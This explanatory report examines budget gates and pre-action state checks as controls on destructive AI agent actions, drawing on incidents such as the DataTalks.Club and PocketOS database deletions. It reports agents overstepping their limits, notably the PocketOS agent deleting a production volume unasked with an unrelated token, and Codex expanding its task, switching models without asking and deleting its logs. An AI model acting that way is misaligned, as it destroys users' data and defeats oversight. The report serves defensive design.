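# Spending limits and pre-action state checks as controls on destructive mistakes by users of AI agents

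## How a user's mistake becomes a large loss, and what the two controls do

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to software, called a harness, that carries out the actions the model chooses. A chatbot only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent's harness runs the command, edits the file or sends the payment, then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Anything the harness can run for the model is called a tool. After collecting 211 competing definitions, the programmer Simon Willison settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

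People misdirect agents for the same ordinary reasons they delete their own files by accident. They name the wrong folder, forget to cap spending, or mistake a live database for a test copy. Two controls are meant to stop such mistakes before they do harm: a software-enforced limit on spending or exposure, and a check of the system's actual state before the agent changes it.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that when a model has tools, a misstatement that a reader could have corrected becomes a change that may be irreversible. The same applies to users' mistakes. Someone who types the wrong database name into a chatbot gets advice about the wrong database, but typing it into an agent may get that database deleted. Agents also work in many steps, so an early assumption that nobody verified can compound the damage because every later step relies on it.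 And when an agent fills a gap with a guess, it typically doesn't tell the user, who then has no chance to object.

The user also has very little time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 reported incidents by how the interaction between person and system broke down. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those 60 the system was working largely on its own. These counts cover only incidents that reached the press and the incident databases, so they don't give a failure rate. At PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms rely on, an agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

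### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the live production database, which held the students' work. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, and added details later in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The two accounts are unusually frank, and together they let readers separate his errors fairly cleanly from the agent's.

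Terraform is a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources (servers, networks, databases) to match a written configuration. Its state file records which real resource each configuration entry refers to, and Terraform uses that record to work out which changes to make. Terraform stores the file on the user's own disk by default, according to *State*, a page by HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform.

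Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the course platform already ran. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recommended a separate Terraform project for the new site. Grigorev overruled it and put both sites in one project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. This mistake was his alone. Nothing broke, but from then on a command meant for the new site could also affect the course platform.

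He was also on a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. He had assumed it was in Amazon's online storage. Without a record of what already existed, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch, about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent began to carry out the plan while he was still puzzling over the number, because he had started Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests. He stopped it partway. He was responsible for the missing file and the permissive mode. The agent was less responsible. It reported a plan nearly twenty times the size he expected and immediately went ahead, though nothing suggests it knew what size to expect.

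For the cleanup, the user told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, to leave production alone, and to show him the list first. These were good instructions. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. The user does not mention seeing a list in either of his accounts of the incident.

Meanwhile Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder, including its state file, from the other computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare old resources with new. He wrongly thought the deletions had finished. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one, and Grigorev did not notice. He told Rootly that the mistake was his, because he had mentioned the archive before checking that the cleanup was over. He seems to have taken too much of the blame, since he had supplied the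 old state file for comparison and the agent used it as the current one.

The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates, so it proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything the state file lists. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been sound before the archive arrived, but the agent had since swapped in a state file that described the course platform. Grigorev found the proposal sensible and let it run. Both were mistaken about which file was loaded, though the agent had less excuse because it had made the swap. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, call the file stale. It was old, but it described production accurately enough for Terraform to find and delete all of it.

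The deletion removed the database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers. Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at two. Then he found that the backups had disappeared too, which he had not known could happen. Around midnight he paid for a higher tier of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including a table of students' answers with 1,943,200 rows. The residual loss, meaning what remains after refunds, backups and other recovery, was a day offline and a larger bill. Without the hidden copy, he would have lost two and a half years of coursework.

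*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan's (2026) report for Fortune, correctly traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that explanation leaves out most of the mechanism. By itself, the missing state file only left Grigorev with some surplus resources. He lost the database only when the file was restored at the wrong moment and in the wrong folder.

### Kinds of user mistake

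A user mistake, unlike an attack, is an error in what a person asked for, configured, permitted or believed. Most user mistakes with agents fall into six kinds.

| Kind | What the person got wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The object of the action | Asking for "the old one" to go, when several old ones exist |
| Wrong amount | The number | Giving a payment in the wrong unit |
| Scope too wide | How far the request reaches | "Remove anything else", with the backup missing from the list of things to keep |
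| False belief about current state | What exists, or what condition it is in | Taking the loaded state file for a list of tonight's duplicates |
| Missing limit | No ceiling on cost or quantity | Leaving a paid job to run overnight without a cap |
| Permission too broad | Access beyond what the task needs | Giving a test job a password that also opens production |

A careful reader might spot a wrong target, a wrong amount or an over-wide scope in the request, but a false belief leaves no trace there. Grigorev's consent to `terraform destroy` was reasonable given the situation he thought he was in. Missing limits and broad permissions destroy nothing by themselves, but they remove what would have contained another error. His permission-free mode did no damage until a plan appeared that he would have refused.

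*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters that an instruction identifies its exact target. The experiment used 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, and phrased each in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague, while keeping the underlying system the same. When the instruction named a unique target and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest reference to the target, that figure fell to 8.6%, and the agent touched a wrong object in 75.1% of runs. Vagueness about the action did less harm, lowering the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%, apparently because an agent can often work out the intended action once the object is certain. Most of the models were small, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may well guess less. The agents were almost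 as likely to act when a mistake would have hit a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when the stakes were low (65.5%).

A precise instruction can still cause damage if its scope is too wide. Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models against the database of an invented shop. One request listed five tables that the application used and told the agent to remove anything else. The list omitted a backup copy of the orders, so an agent that deleted the copy was following the instruction exactly. Of the 392 trials that the study counted as losses, 215 lost only that backup copy, some through this request and some through another that asked for disk space.

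Research on human error also distinguishes slips from mistakes. Donald Norman's *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines a slip as an error in which the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises the psychologist James Reason's version, in which slips and lapses come from failures in storing or executing a plan, while a mistake comes from choosing the wrong goal or the wrong means to it. "Mistake" is narrower here than in "user mistake", which includes slips. *Reducing number entry errors* applies the distinction to an expense claim. A person who hits the wrong key has slipped, while one who carefully copies the figure from the wrong receipt has made a mistake, though the number on the screen may be equally wrong in both cases.

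HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that an error can be hard to place in a single category. Grigorev's missing state file is an example. He says he forgot it, which makes it a lapse, but he also says he assumed it was already in remote storage, which makes it a mistake.

The distinction still matters for designing a control because it predicts whether asking the person again will help. Someone who has slipped knows what they meant, so a second look at "delete 1,000 records" may be enough for them to see the extra zero. Someone who is mistaken will confirm the action, as Grigorev did when he saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and agreed with it. To stop that kind of error, a control has to supply a fact the person does not have.

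### Whose error it was

Most recorded incidents, like this one, combine errors by both parties, although no catalogue measures this directly. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They found 72 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm in actual use, and 62 of these involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite that somebody had connected to the live database. However, their labels record only the cause closest to the agent's decision. The DataTalks.Club deletion is labelled "wrong target", which is correct but leaves out the shared project, the missing file and the permissive mode.

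The same team then tested how much the hazard contributes to the harm. They rebuilt incidents as offline simulations and paired nearly all of them with a copy that differed only in lacking the suspected hazard. Across the 48 rebuilds without an attacker, five models caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The hazard was therefore nearly necessary for the harm but not sufficient, since the agents avoided the harm in most runs where the hazard was present. Not every such hazard is a user's mistake, but this is the pattern to expect when a loss requires errors by both the user and the agent.

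Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *The Agent Incident Registry*, using a separate collection of 487 records. Of these, 92 are safety failures with no adversary, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. They treat agent failures as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access and delegated authority.

Blame can stay disputed for a long time. Wang, Alam and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records against better sources, usually in a number, a date or a model's name. In one case, the headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, while the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error. Nolan relays a Financial Times report that an AWS outage in December 2025 followed engineers' decision to let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Amazon calls it user error.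 According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes.

Lawyers and insurers may need to know whether the user or the agent caused an error. A control that runs before the action works without this information, because it checks the action and the system. Deleting the wrong database is the same action whether the user named it, the agent guessed it, or both contributed to the error.

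### What the two gates do

A gate is a check outside the model that runs before an action and can stop it. Instructions to the model, such as Grigorev's order to leave production alone, are not gates, because a model can misread them, forget them or follow them based on a false belief. Kaya and colleagues compare his loss with the deletions at PocketOS and at SaaStr, a business whose founder was building with the software company Replit's coding agent. The instructions did not stop the agent in any of the three cases.

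A budget gate refuses an action that would take spending, or another counted exposure such as records deleted or messages sent, past a set limit. A state check reads the current state of the affected system and refuses an action whose preconditions do not hold. A precondition is a fact about the system that must be true before the action may go ahead, such as that the invoice is unpaid or the table is empty.

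A budget gate based on dollars would almost certainly have done nothing on the night of 26 February, because an hour of duplicate servers costs little and `terraform destroy` lowers the bill. A gate that limited each plan to ten new resources would have blocked the initial plan for a hundred, and Grigorev would have gone looking for his state file with no duplicates to clean up.

A deletion limit high enough to allow the legitimate cleanup of duplicates might also have allowed the deletion of production. The plan for about a hundred resources covered both sites, and five or six of those belonged to the new one, so production had roughly 95. There could have been up to a hundred duplicates, depending on how far the agent had got when the user stopped it. The control would also have to count the resources each command deletes, because a single `terraform destroy` can remove two resources or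 two hundred. A limit of zero databases would have saved the data, but that amounts to a ban on deleting databases, and it would also have stopped the user from removing a duplicate database if the agent had created one.

State checks fit this case better, and there were at least two places for one. A check before the first plan ran could have required the state file to list the resources that already existed in the account. It listed none of them, so the check would have blocked the plan. A check before `terraform destroy` could have required every database on the list to date from that evening, and it would have failed because the course database was far older. That check could instead have required a backup that the same command would not delete. As far as anyone could tell from Grigorev's account, no such backup existed.

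The usefulness of a pre-action state check depends on where it gets its information. According to HashiCorp, Terraform already refreshes its state file against the real infrastructure before any operation, but the refresh covers only the resources listed in the file. The empty state file left nothing to compare, and the old file's entries pointed to real resources, including ones Grigorev did not mean to delete. A useful check would have had to query AWS for what existed and when it was created, then compare the results with what he meant to delete.

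Neither control would have prevented the first error of the evening, which was putting two sites in one project. That was a design decision with a known downside, and nothing about the system ruled it out. A state check also can't test a precondition that nobody thought to write. Afterwards Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. This amounts to a state check with one precondition, that the protection setting is off before anything is deleted. As he says in the alexeyondata post, anyone with the right access can turn the setting off from the command line.

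Gates make errors of their own. A false block is a legitimate action that a gate stopped. Three measures show how well a gate tells legitimate actions from harmful ones. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the gate stops. Block precision is the share of the gate's blocks that were right. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through. Suppose an agent attempts *L* legitimate and *H* harmful actions, and the gate stops *f* of the former and *h* of the latter. Then

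- false-block rate = *f* / *L*
- block precision = *h* / (*f* + *h*)
- miss rate = (*H* − *h*) / *H*

No single measure is enough to evaluate a gate. A gate that stops every action misses no hazardous ones but also completes no safe ones, so Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the share of hazardous actions stopped reported alongside the share of safe actions completed.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a software team where two coding agents issued DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a database table, against production systems. In both cases, the developer had recently created the table as scratch space and intended to rebuild it, and the deletion was authorised and harmless. A gate that refused every DROP TABLE in production would have made two blocks that day, both false, for a block precision of zero. A state check on who had created each table, and when, could have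 let both through.

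## Choosing which actions to gate and where to enforce the gate

An action's effect, meaning what it changes and who could reverse the change, is a better guide to whether to gate it than the command's name. Two DROP TABLE commands can put very different things at risk, but a gate based on the name refuses both.

### Sorting tools by effect

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, sorts actions into four classes. A read does not change the outside world. A reversible write has an exact inverse. A compensable write has no exact inverse, but a further action, such as refunding a wrong charge, leads to an acceptable state. An irreversible write has no compensation, or only compensation that is too burdensome.

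Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action reversible only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. They have a separate category for actions that are hard to recover from, where the repair needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. The DataTalks.Club deletion was of this kind, because only AWS staff could find the surviving copy. When choosing gates, it is safer to treat such actions as irreversible, since the user can't count on recovery. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) similarly treats deleting a file from a remote store as irreversible if the software running the agent does not control that store.

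The following procedure builds on Waghmare and Sufi's rules.

1. List every tool the agent can reach, including general ones such as a command line, and every password or key it could find.
2. Class each tool by the worst effect it can have. Treat an unknown tool as irreversible.
3. Lower the class for particular arguments only where they provably make the call milder, such as a preview option that writes nothing.
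4. Try out each undo on a test copy, including the case where someone else has changed the same thing since.
5. Estimate the most that one call could cost, and the most that a day of calls could cost, and then choose the gate.

A tool call's arguments don't always show what it will do. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that writes. Tool makers' own descriptions are not much more reliable. Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, which lets a maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 MCP tools themselves and found comparable hints for 481. For 118 of those, the hints implied a different class from their label, and they had labelled ten tools with read-only hints as irreversible. MCP also has no hint for marking an action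 as compensable.

Their own labels are unreliable drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with suggestions from an AI system, and of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The sample contained all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but the review gave that rating to only two tools. The gap came partly from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it. A cautious team should expect few of its writes to be fully reversible.

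Testing the undo matters because an undo has preconditions of its own. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. In another test, which used Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, the usual command for undoing the last version removed the colleague's newer version from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a third, undoing the creation of a database table also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. A test that only compared the database before the agent's action and after the undo would have passed, because the two states were identical.

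### Matching the gate to the effect

Most tools need no gate. In Waghmare and Sufi's collection, 333 of the 536 tools (62.1%) change nothing, but 115 of the remaining 203 are labeled irreversible.

| Effect | Example | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Listing the files in a folder | None, or a budget gate if each read costs money |
| Reversible write | Editing a private file after saving a copy | None for a single write; a budget gate on the number of writes if the agent can make many |
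| Compensable write | Booking a ticket that carries a cancellation fee | A budget gate on the cost of putting things right, plus a state check if that is possible only under some condition |
| Irreversible write | Deleting a database, sending an email | A state check, plus a budget gate on the quantity deleted, sent or paid |

A budget gate suits compensable writes because each mistake causes a known loss, so a budget can limit the total. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similar policy, in which the agent either asks a person first or acts within a budget that the person has already approved. The loss from an irreversible write isn't known in this way. The write has to be right the first time, so checking the state of the affected system matters more than counting writes. The budget gate is a backstop for mistakes that the state check misses, and it can also cap the running total of irreversible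 actions.

Waghmare and Sufi would let an agent take irreversible actions only with explicit authorisation, which is a stricter rule than the table's. But asking for authorisation does little to protect a user who is mistaken about the facts, as Grigorev was. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agent memory, gates only irreversible tools and checks the facts instead. For example, a refund stays blocked until the agent has settled or withdrawn its belief that the customer qualifies for one.

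Refusing an action merely because nobody can undo it is a poor policy. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse a proposed call, scores the sequence, and refuses the call if the score is too low. They tried it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the shop, the gate mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers legitimately ask for. It blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges attempted by gpt-oss-120B, whose score in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

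The airline results look better, since four of the six models improved, but the benefit may simply have come from stopping a weak agent from acting. When Kang and colleagues reduced the gate to one that refused nearly every write, one of those four models gained about as much (0.087) as with the full gate (0.080). Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the false-block rate is unknown.

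Sorting tools into finer classes reduces interruptions only if the gate treats those classes differently. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without an attacker and found that their gate would have required approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for a crude rule that only separates reads from writes. Their replay prompted the user for every compensable, hard-to-recover or irreversible action, and gave compensable actions no budget to draw on.

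Reversibility also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. Deleting a scratch file is irreversible but trivial, while a wrong payment that the bank will eventually return can ruin a small firm before the money comes back. The procedure therefore ends with an estimate of the harm.

That estimate has to be based on what the action does. Many agent products already meter what the model costs to run, usually by the token (a word or part of a word). This figure is always available, but it measures how much text the model reads and writes. A short request can delete a database, while a long and expensive session may only read files. A cap on model usage helps prevent runaway bills and may stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it puts almost no limit on the damage from any single call.

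### Permission tiers on Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes permissions for an agent that manages a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers on which the Kubernetes software runs applications. The permissions depend on both the tool's effect and whether the agent uses it in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, or in production, the live system.

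| Tool tier | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change, do a trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and applies the draft |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | Needs approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

The "propose" row is the most useful idea here. For most tools that change something, the agent also gets a version that only drafts the change, which a person can read before anything happens. A draft that shows what the change would do to the real system may give a mistaken user the fact they are missing. Grigorev began to doubt his first plan when he saw a hundred resources in it.

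The tiers are too coarse to work alone. Changing how many copies of an application are running is routine, but setting the number to zero takes the application offline. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a rule that checks the arguments and forbids zero. The design also limits the number of calls and changes, and a circuit breaker hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs. Podala Narasimha gives no measured results for the design. Its ban on all deletions in production would also stop harmless ones, though the agent could still draft the change for a person to apply.

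The table also works only if the gate uses the column for the target's actual environment. An agent that wrongly treats its target as staging will request staging permissions, so the gate has to look up the target's environment itself. This kind of mistake led to the PocketOS deletion.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what happened about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

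The agent found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage a database sits on, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups were deleted too.

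The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping car-rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). This contradicted Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of the past few months. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, as one of its staff later explained (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

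The remaining loss was therefore a few days of disruption and a lot of manual work. As at DataTalks.Club, the provider had a copy that the customer could not see. Both recoveries were lucky, so they do not justify classing database deletion as reversible.

The agent was given written rules in Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules. One prohibited guessing. Another prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This confession attracted most of the press attention, but it is weak evidence about what went wrong, because a model composes such an explanation after the event. The wording of the rules is more informative. The second rule covers Git commands, and the agent deleted the volume with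 a web request. Any human colleague would have understood that the rule's purpose extended to databases. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", which seems right, because when a rule exists only as text, both extending it to a new case and obeying it depend on the model's judgement when it acts.

Crane also made a user mistake, or perhaps two. He created a token with far broader permissions than the job needed, and he misunderstood what it could do. He blames Railway for both because nothing warned him when he created the token, and he writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

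Each is partly right. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment of one project. All three restrict where a token works, but none comes with a list of permitted operations. The web addresses Crane managed probably belonged to the production services. If so, even the narrowest suitable token would have been a production token, and it could presumably have deleted the production volume. He needed a token that could only change addresses. In the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a Railway customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token to give to an agent. The accepted answer was that none exists. It suggested using Railway's MCP server and relying, again, on a written rule that the agent must ask before doing anything destructive.

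### Where to enforce the rule

A rule can go in the prompt, in the tool, in a layer between the agent and its tools, or with the provider whose system the action changes. A rule in the prompt is worth having because it is easy to write and can cover situations that can't be coded, but it does not gate the action.

A rule inside the tool is much firmer, and some tools already enforce their own. The simplest approach is to leave out the dangerous ability. Podala Narasimha's design includes a tool that can open a draft change for review but cannot apply it. However, such a rule limits only what the agent does through that tool. An agent with a command line can reach the same system in other ways, as the PocketOS agent did when it reached Railway with `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests.

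A layer between the agent and its tools can apply one set of rules to all of them. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, give a precise example. Their gate runs in compiled code outside the model. It allows a call to tool *t* with arguments *p*, made for user *u*, only if all three of these conditions hold:

- *t* ∈ *S*
- *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*)
- *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

*S* is the list of tools the agent may use. *I* is the impact of the call, which the tool's author declares: 0 for a read, 1 for a write and 2 for a deletion. A tool's impact can vary with its arguments. The ceiling *σ* comes from whoever starts the task, never from the model, and *c* is an optional lower cap on that tool. *C* is the answer from an outside service that has information about the resource, and the gate treats no answer as a refusal. If a user starts a task with a ceiling of 1 and the model tries to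 delete a file, the call has an impact of 2, so the gate blocks it.

This arrangement keeps the decision away from the model, but two of the inputs still come from people who can be wrong. A user who sets the ceiling at 2 for convenience makes much the same mistake as Grigorev did with his permission-free mode. The tool's author has to recognise which calls are deletions, which is easy for a tool called "delete file" but hard for a command line, where the deletion may be a few words inside a web request. The three impact levels also don't distinguish a scratch table from a customer database. The outside service could make that distinction if it queried the affected system before answering, and a state check would fit there. Guerin and Guerin's experiments measured speed and task completion, so they don't show how well the gate separates harmful calls from legitimate ones.

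A layer in the middle can also delay an action instead of refusing it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions, such as sending a message, until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Until then, the agent can abandon the action without consequences. This protection depends on someone classifying the action correctly beforehand.

All such layers work only on calls that pass through them. In Podala Narasimha's design, the network gives the agent no direct route to the cluster, and the cluster's own interface deliberately repeats some of the same rules. The layer near the agent can use more context, such as who asked for the change and why, while the check at the cluster still applies if the agent bypasses that layer with a stolen token.

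For PocketOS, only Railway was certain to be in the path of the call. But Railway's own enforcement had failed too. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but its older programming interface deleted immediately. A provider has to enforce its rule at a layer that every route into the system passes through, or agents will sooner or later use a route without it. A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the programming interface, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

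The delay suits a provider like Railway, which receives legitimate deletion requests from automated scripts all day and can't tell them apart from an agent's mistaken but authenticated request. Refusing such requests would have blocked many legitimate ones. Delaying every deletion blocks nobody and makes each one reversible for two days, but someone still has to notice the mistake in that time. Crane noticed almost immediately, but a user who wrongly believes that a database is unused may not miss it for a month.

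It makes sense to gate irreversible actions both near the agent, where the most is known about what the user wants, and at the provider, where enforcement is most certain. A state check near the agent could have compared the volume's environment with the task's and detected that the volume was in production while the task was meant for staging. The provider's delay would then cover calls that never reached the check.

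### Hard limits and soft settings in DX Terminal Pro

The fullest account of a system that combined written settings with enforced limits is *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026). They ran the system, a trading experiment called DX Terminal Pro, for 21 days. Users funded 3,505 agents with real ether (ETH), a cryptocurrency, and the agents traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with no purpose beyond speculation. Each agent's funds sat in a vault, a blockchain program that controls what can happen to the money. Users could adjust settings, pause the agent or withdraw ether that was not tied up in tokens, but in normal operation only the agent could choose a trade.

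Software ran each agent about 12 to 15 times an hour, and each time the agent had to buy, sell or record an observation. Over the three weeks, the agents made 7.5 million decisions and took about 300,000 blockchain actions, with roughly $20 million in trading volume. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees.

Some of the controls were hard limits, enforced in code outside the model:

- a maximum trade size, which could lie anywhere from 5% to 100% of the ether available
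- a maximum slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one), from 0.1% to 50%
- checks that the vault held enough to make the trade and that the trade would return a minimum amount
- a list of tokens the agent was allowed to trade

The maximum trade size is a budget gate, and the balance check is a simple state check. The vault's own restriction matters more than any of these. It let the agent's side only submit trades, so an agent could not withdraw money, change its own settings or call other programs. PocketOS needed a token restricted in a similar way.

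The hard limits on trade size and slippage gave little protection to a vault that set both at the top of their ranges. The trade-size limit also applied to each trade separately, and none of the hard limits that Barton and colleagues list caps a vault's total trading or fees. Buying a token and selling it straight back costs about 4.5% of the sum, so an agent with a low trade-size limit could still lose a lot by trading often. The waiting times meant to prevent this, such as 40 minutes between selling a token and buying it again, were only instructions in the prompt.

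The remaining controls were soft in the same way. Users set five sliders from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification, and could add a strategy in their own words. Software turned the settings and strategy into text for the model. This worked reasonably well during the live run, when agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of their decisions and those on the highest in 16.8%.

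It took 24 revisions of the prompt to get there. At one point the team tried to pace the agents by specifying, for each activity level, a minimum share of decisions that should be observations. The team meant these percentages as loose guidance, but the model treated them as targets. A few revisions later, agents at level 5, the most active setting on the user's slider, traded in 8.3% of their decisions, compared with 10.7% at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4. The team restored the intended order by replacing the percentages with comparative wording.

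Agents similarly misread the phrase "allocate up to 33%" as a target rather than a ceiling, and some of them traded at every opportunity to get back to 33%, paying the fee each time. A budget gate can't fail in this way, because code that compares a trade with a ceiling does nothing to trades below it. Moving the sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of the model's reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. Agents also invented rules and, in early tests, cited them in 57% of decisions to sell. Rewording cut that to 3%, which is still too high for a control that is supposed to prevent losses.

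Some failures began with the user. A person might write a strategy of holding tokens permanently but set the slider for a short holding time. Barton and colleagues point out that software could flag the contradiction before the agent starts trading. It could also ask for details when the user's strategy is only "outperform", with no exit rule or limit on risk. They propose these checks but report no results for them. The checks would catch mistakes while the user is still on the settings page. Ordinary code can easily compare two sliders, but comparing a slider with free text probably takes a language model, which will sometimes be wrong. A warning that the user can dismiss therefore seems better than a refusal.

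DX Terminal Pro also shows that model usage is a poor measure of risk. The system used roughly 70 billion tokens of text, or about 9,300 per decision. An agent on the largest trade-size setting spent around 95% of its available ether when it bought, but it read the same kind of prompt before buying as before deciding to do nothing.

The paper's headline reliability figure is that 99.9% of transactions settled successfully, but this covers only trades that had passed the policy checks and gone to the blockchain. It doesn't measure the false-block rate, since it could still have been 99.9% if the checks had wrongly stopped half of all legitimate trades. It doesn't measure the miss rate either, since a trade the user never wanted can still settle successfully. Barton and colleagues write that they counted rejected outputs separately, but they publish no count, even in the appendix.

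## Building a spending limit that acts before the money is spent

DX Terminal Pro capped the size of each trade but not a vault's total spending. A per-trade cap is easier to build because the software only has to compare each trade with the limit. Enforcing a cap on total spending also requires figures for what the agent has already spent, what it has committed to calls still running, and what the next call will cost. Agents often run in parallel, and many prices become known only after the call, so the check may have to rely on outdated or estimated figures.

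### Runaway bills

In May 2026, an agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Its operator wanted an index of the network and had given the agent a key to an AWS account. Lan Tian (2026) reports in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the operator shut the agent down after about a day and faced an AWS bill of $6,531.30. AWS later cut the charge to $1,894, according to Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell. The operator blamed the agent for repeatedly deploying the same template (a file that lists cloud resources to create), which produced duplicate servers. All of this rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. One section of Lan Tian's post is about wasting the agent's AWS traffic, so other people may have added to the bill on purpose.

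An accounting agent at a financial-services company lost far more in far less time. Churchill (2026) relays the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, drawing on a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The agent was reconciling a ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to fix the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Each call cost a little over $3 on average, so no single call would have looked alarming.

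The largest figure, an estimated $78,000 spent by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, is also the least certain because the agent had deleted most of its logs. On 10 July 2026, a user with no spending cap in place asked Codex to check part of a product's user interface. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, the agent started 826 child tasks, moved to a more capable model without asking, and extended the job to security audits and release work.

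Overruns like these recur, but nobody knows how often. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns in 21 agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. Most were much smaller. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days, and the worst case Khan singles out cost about $2,150.

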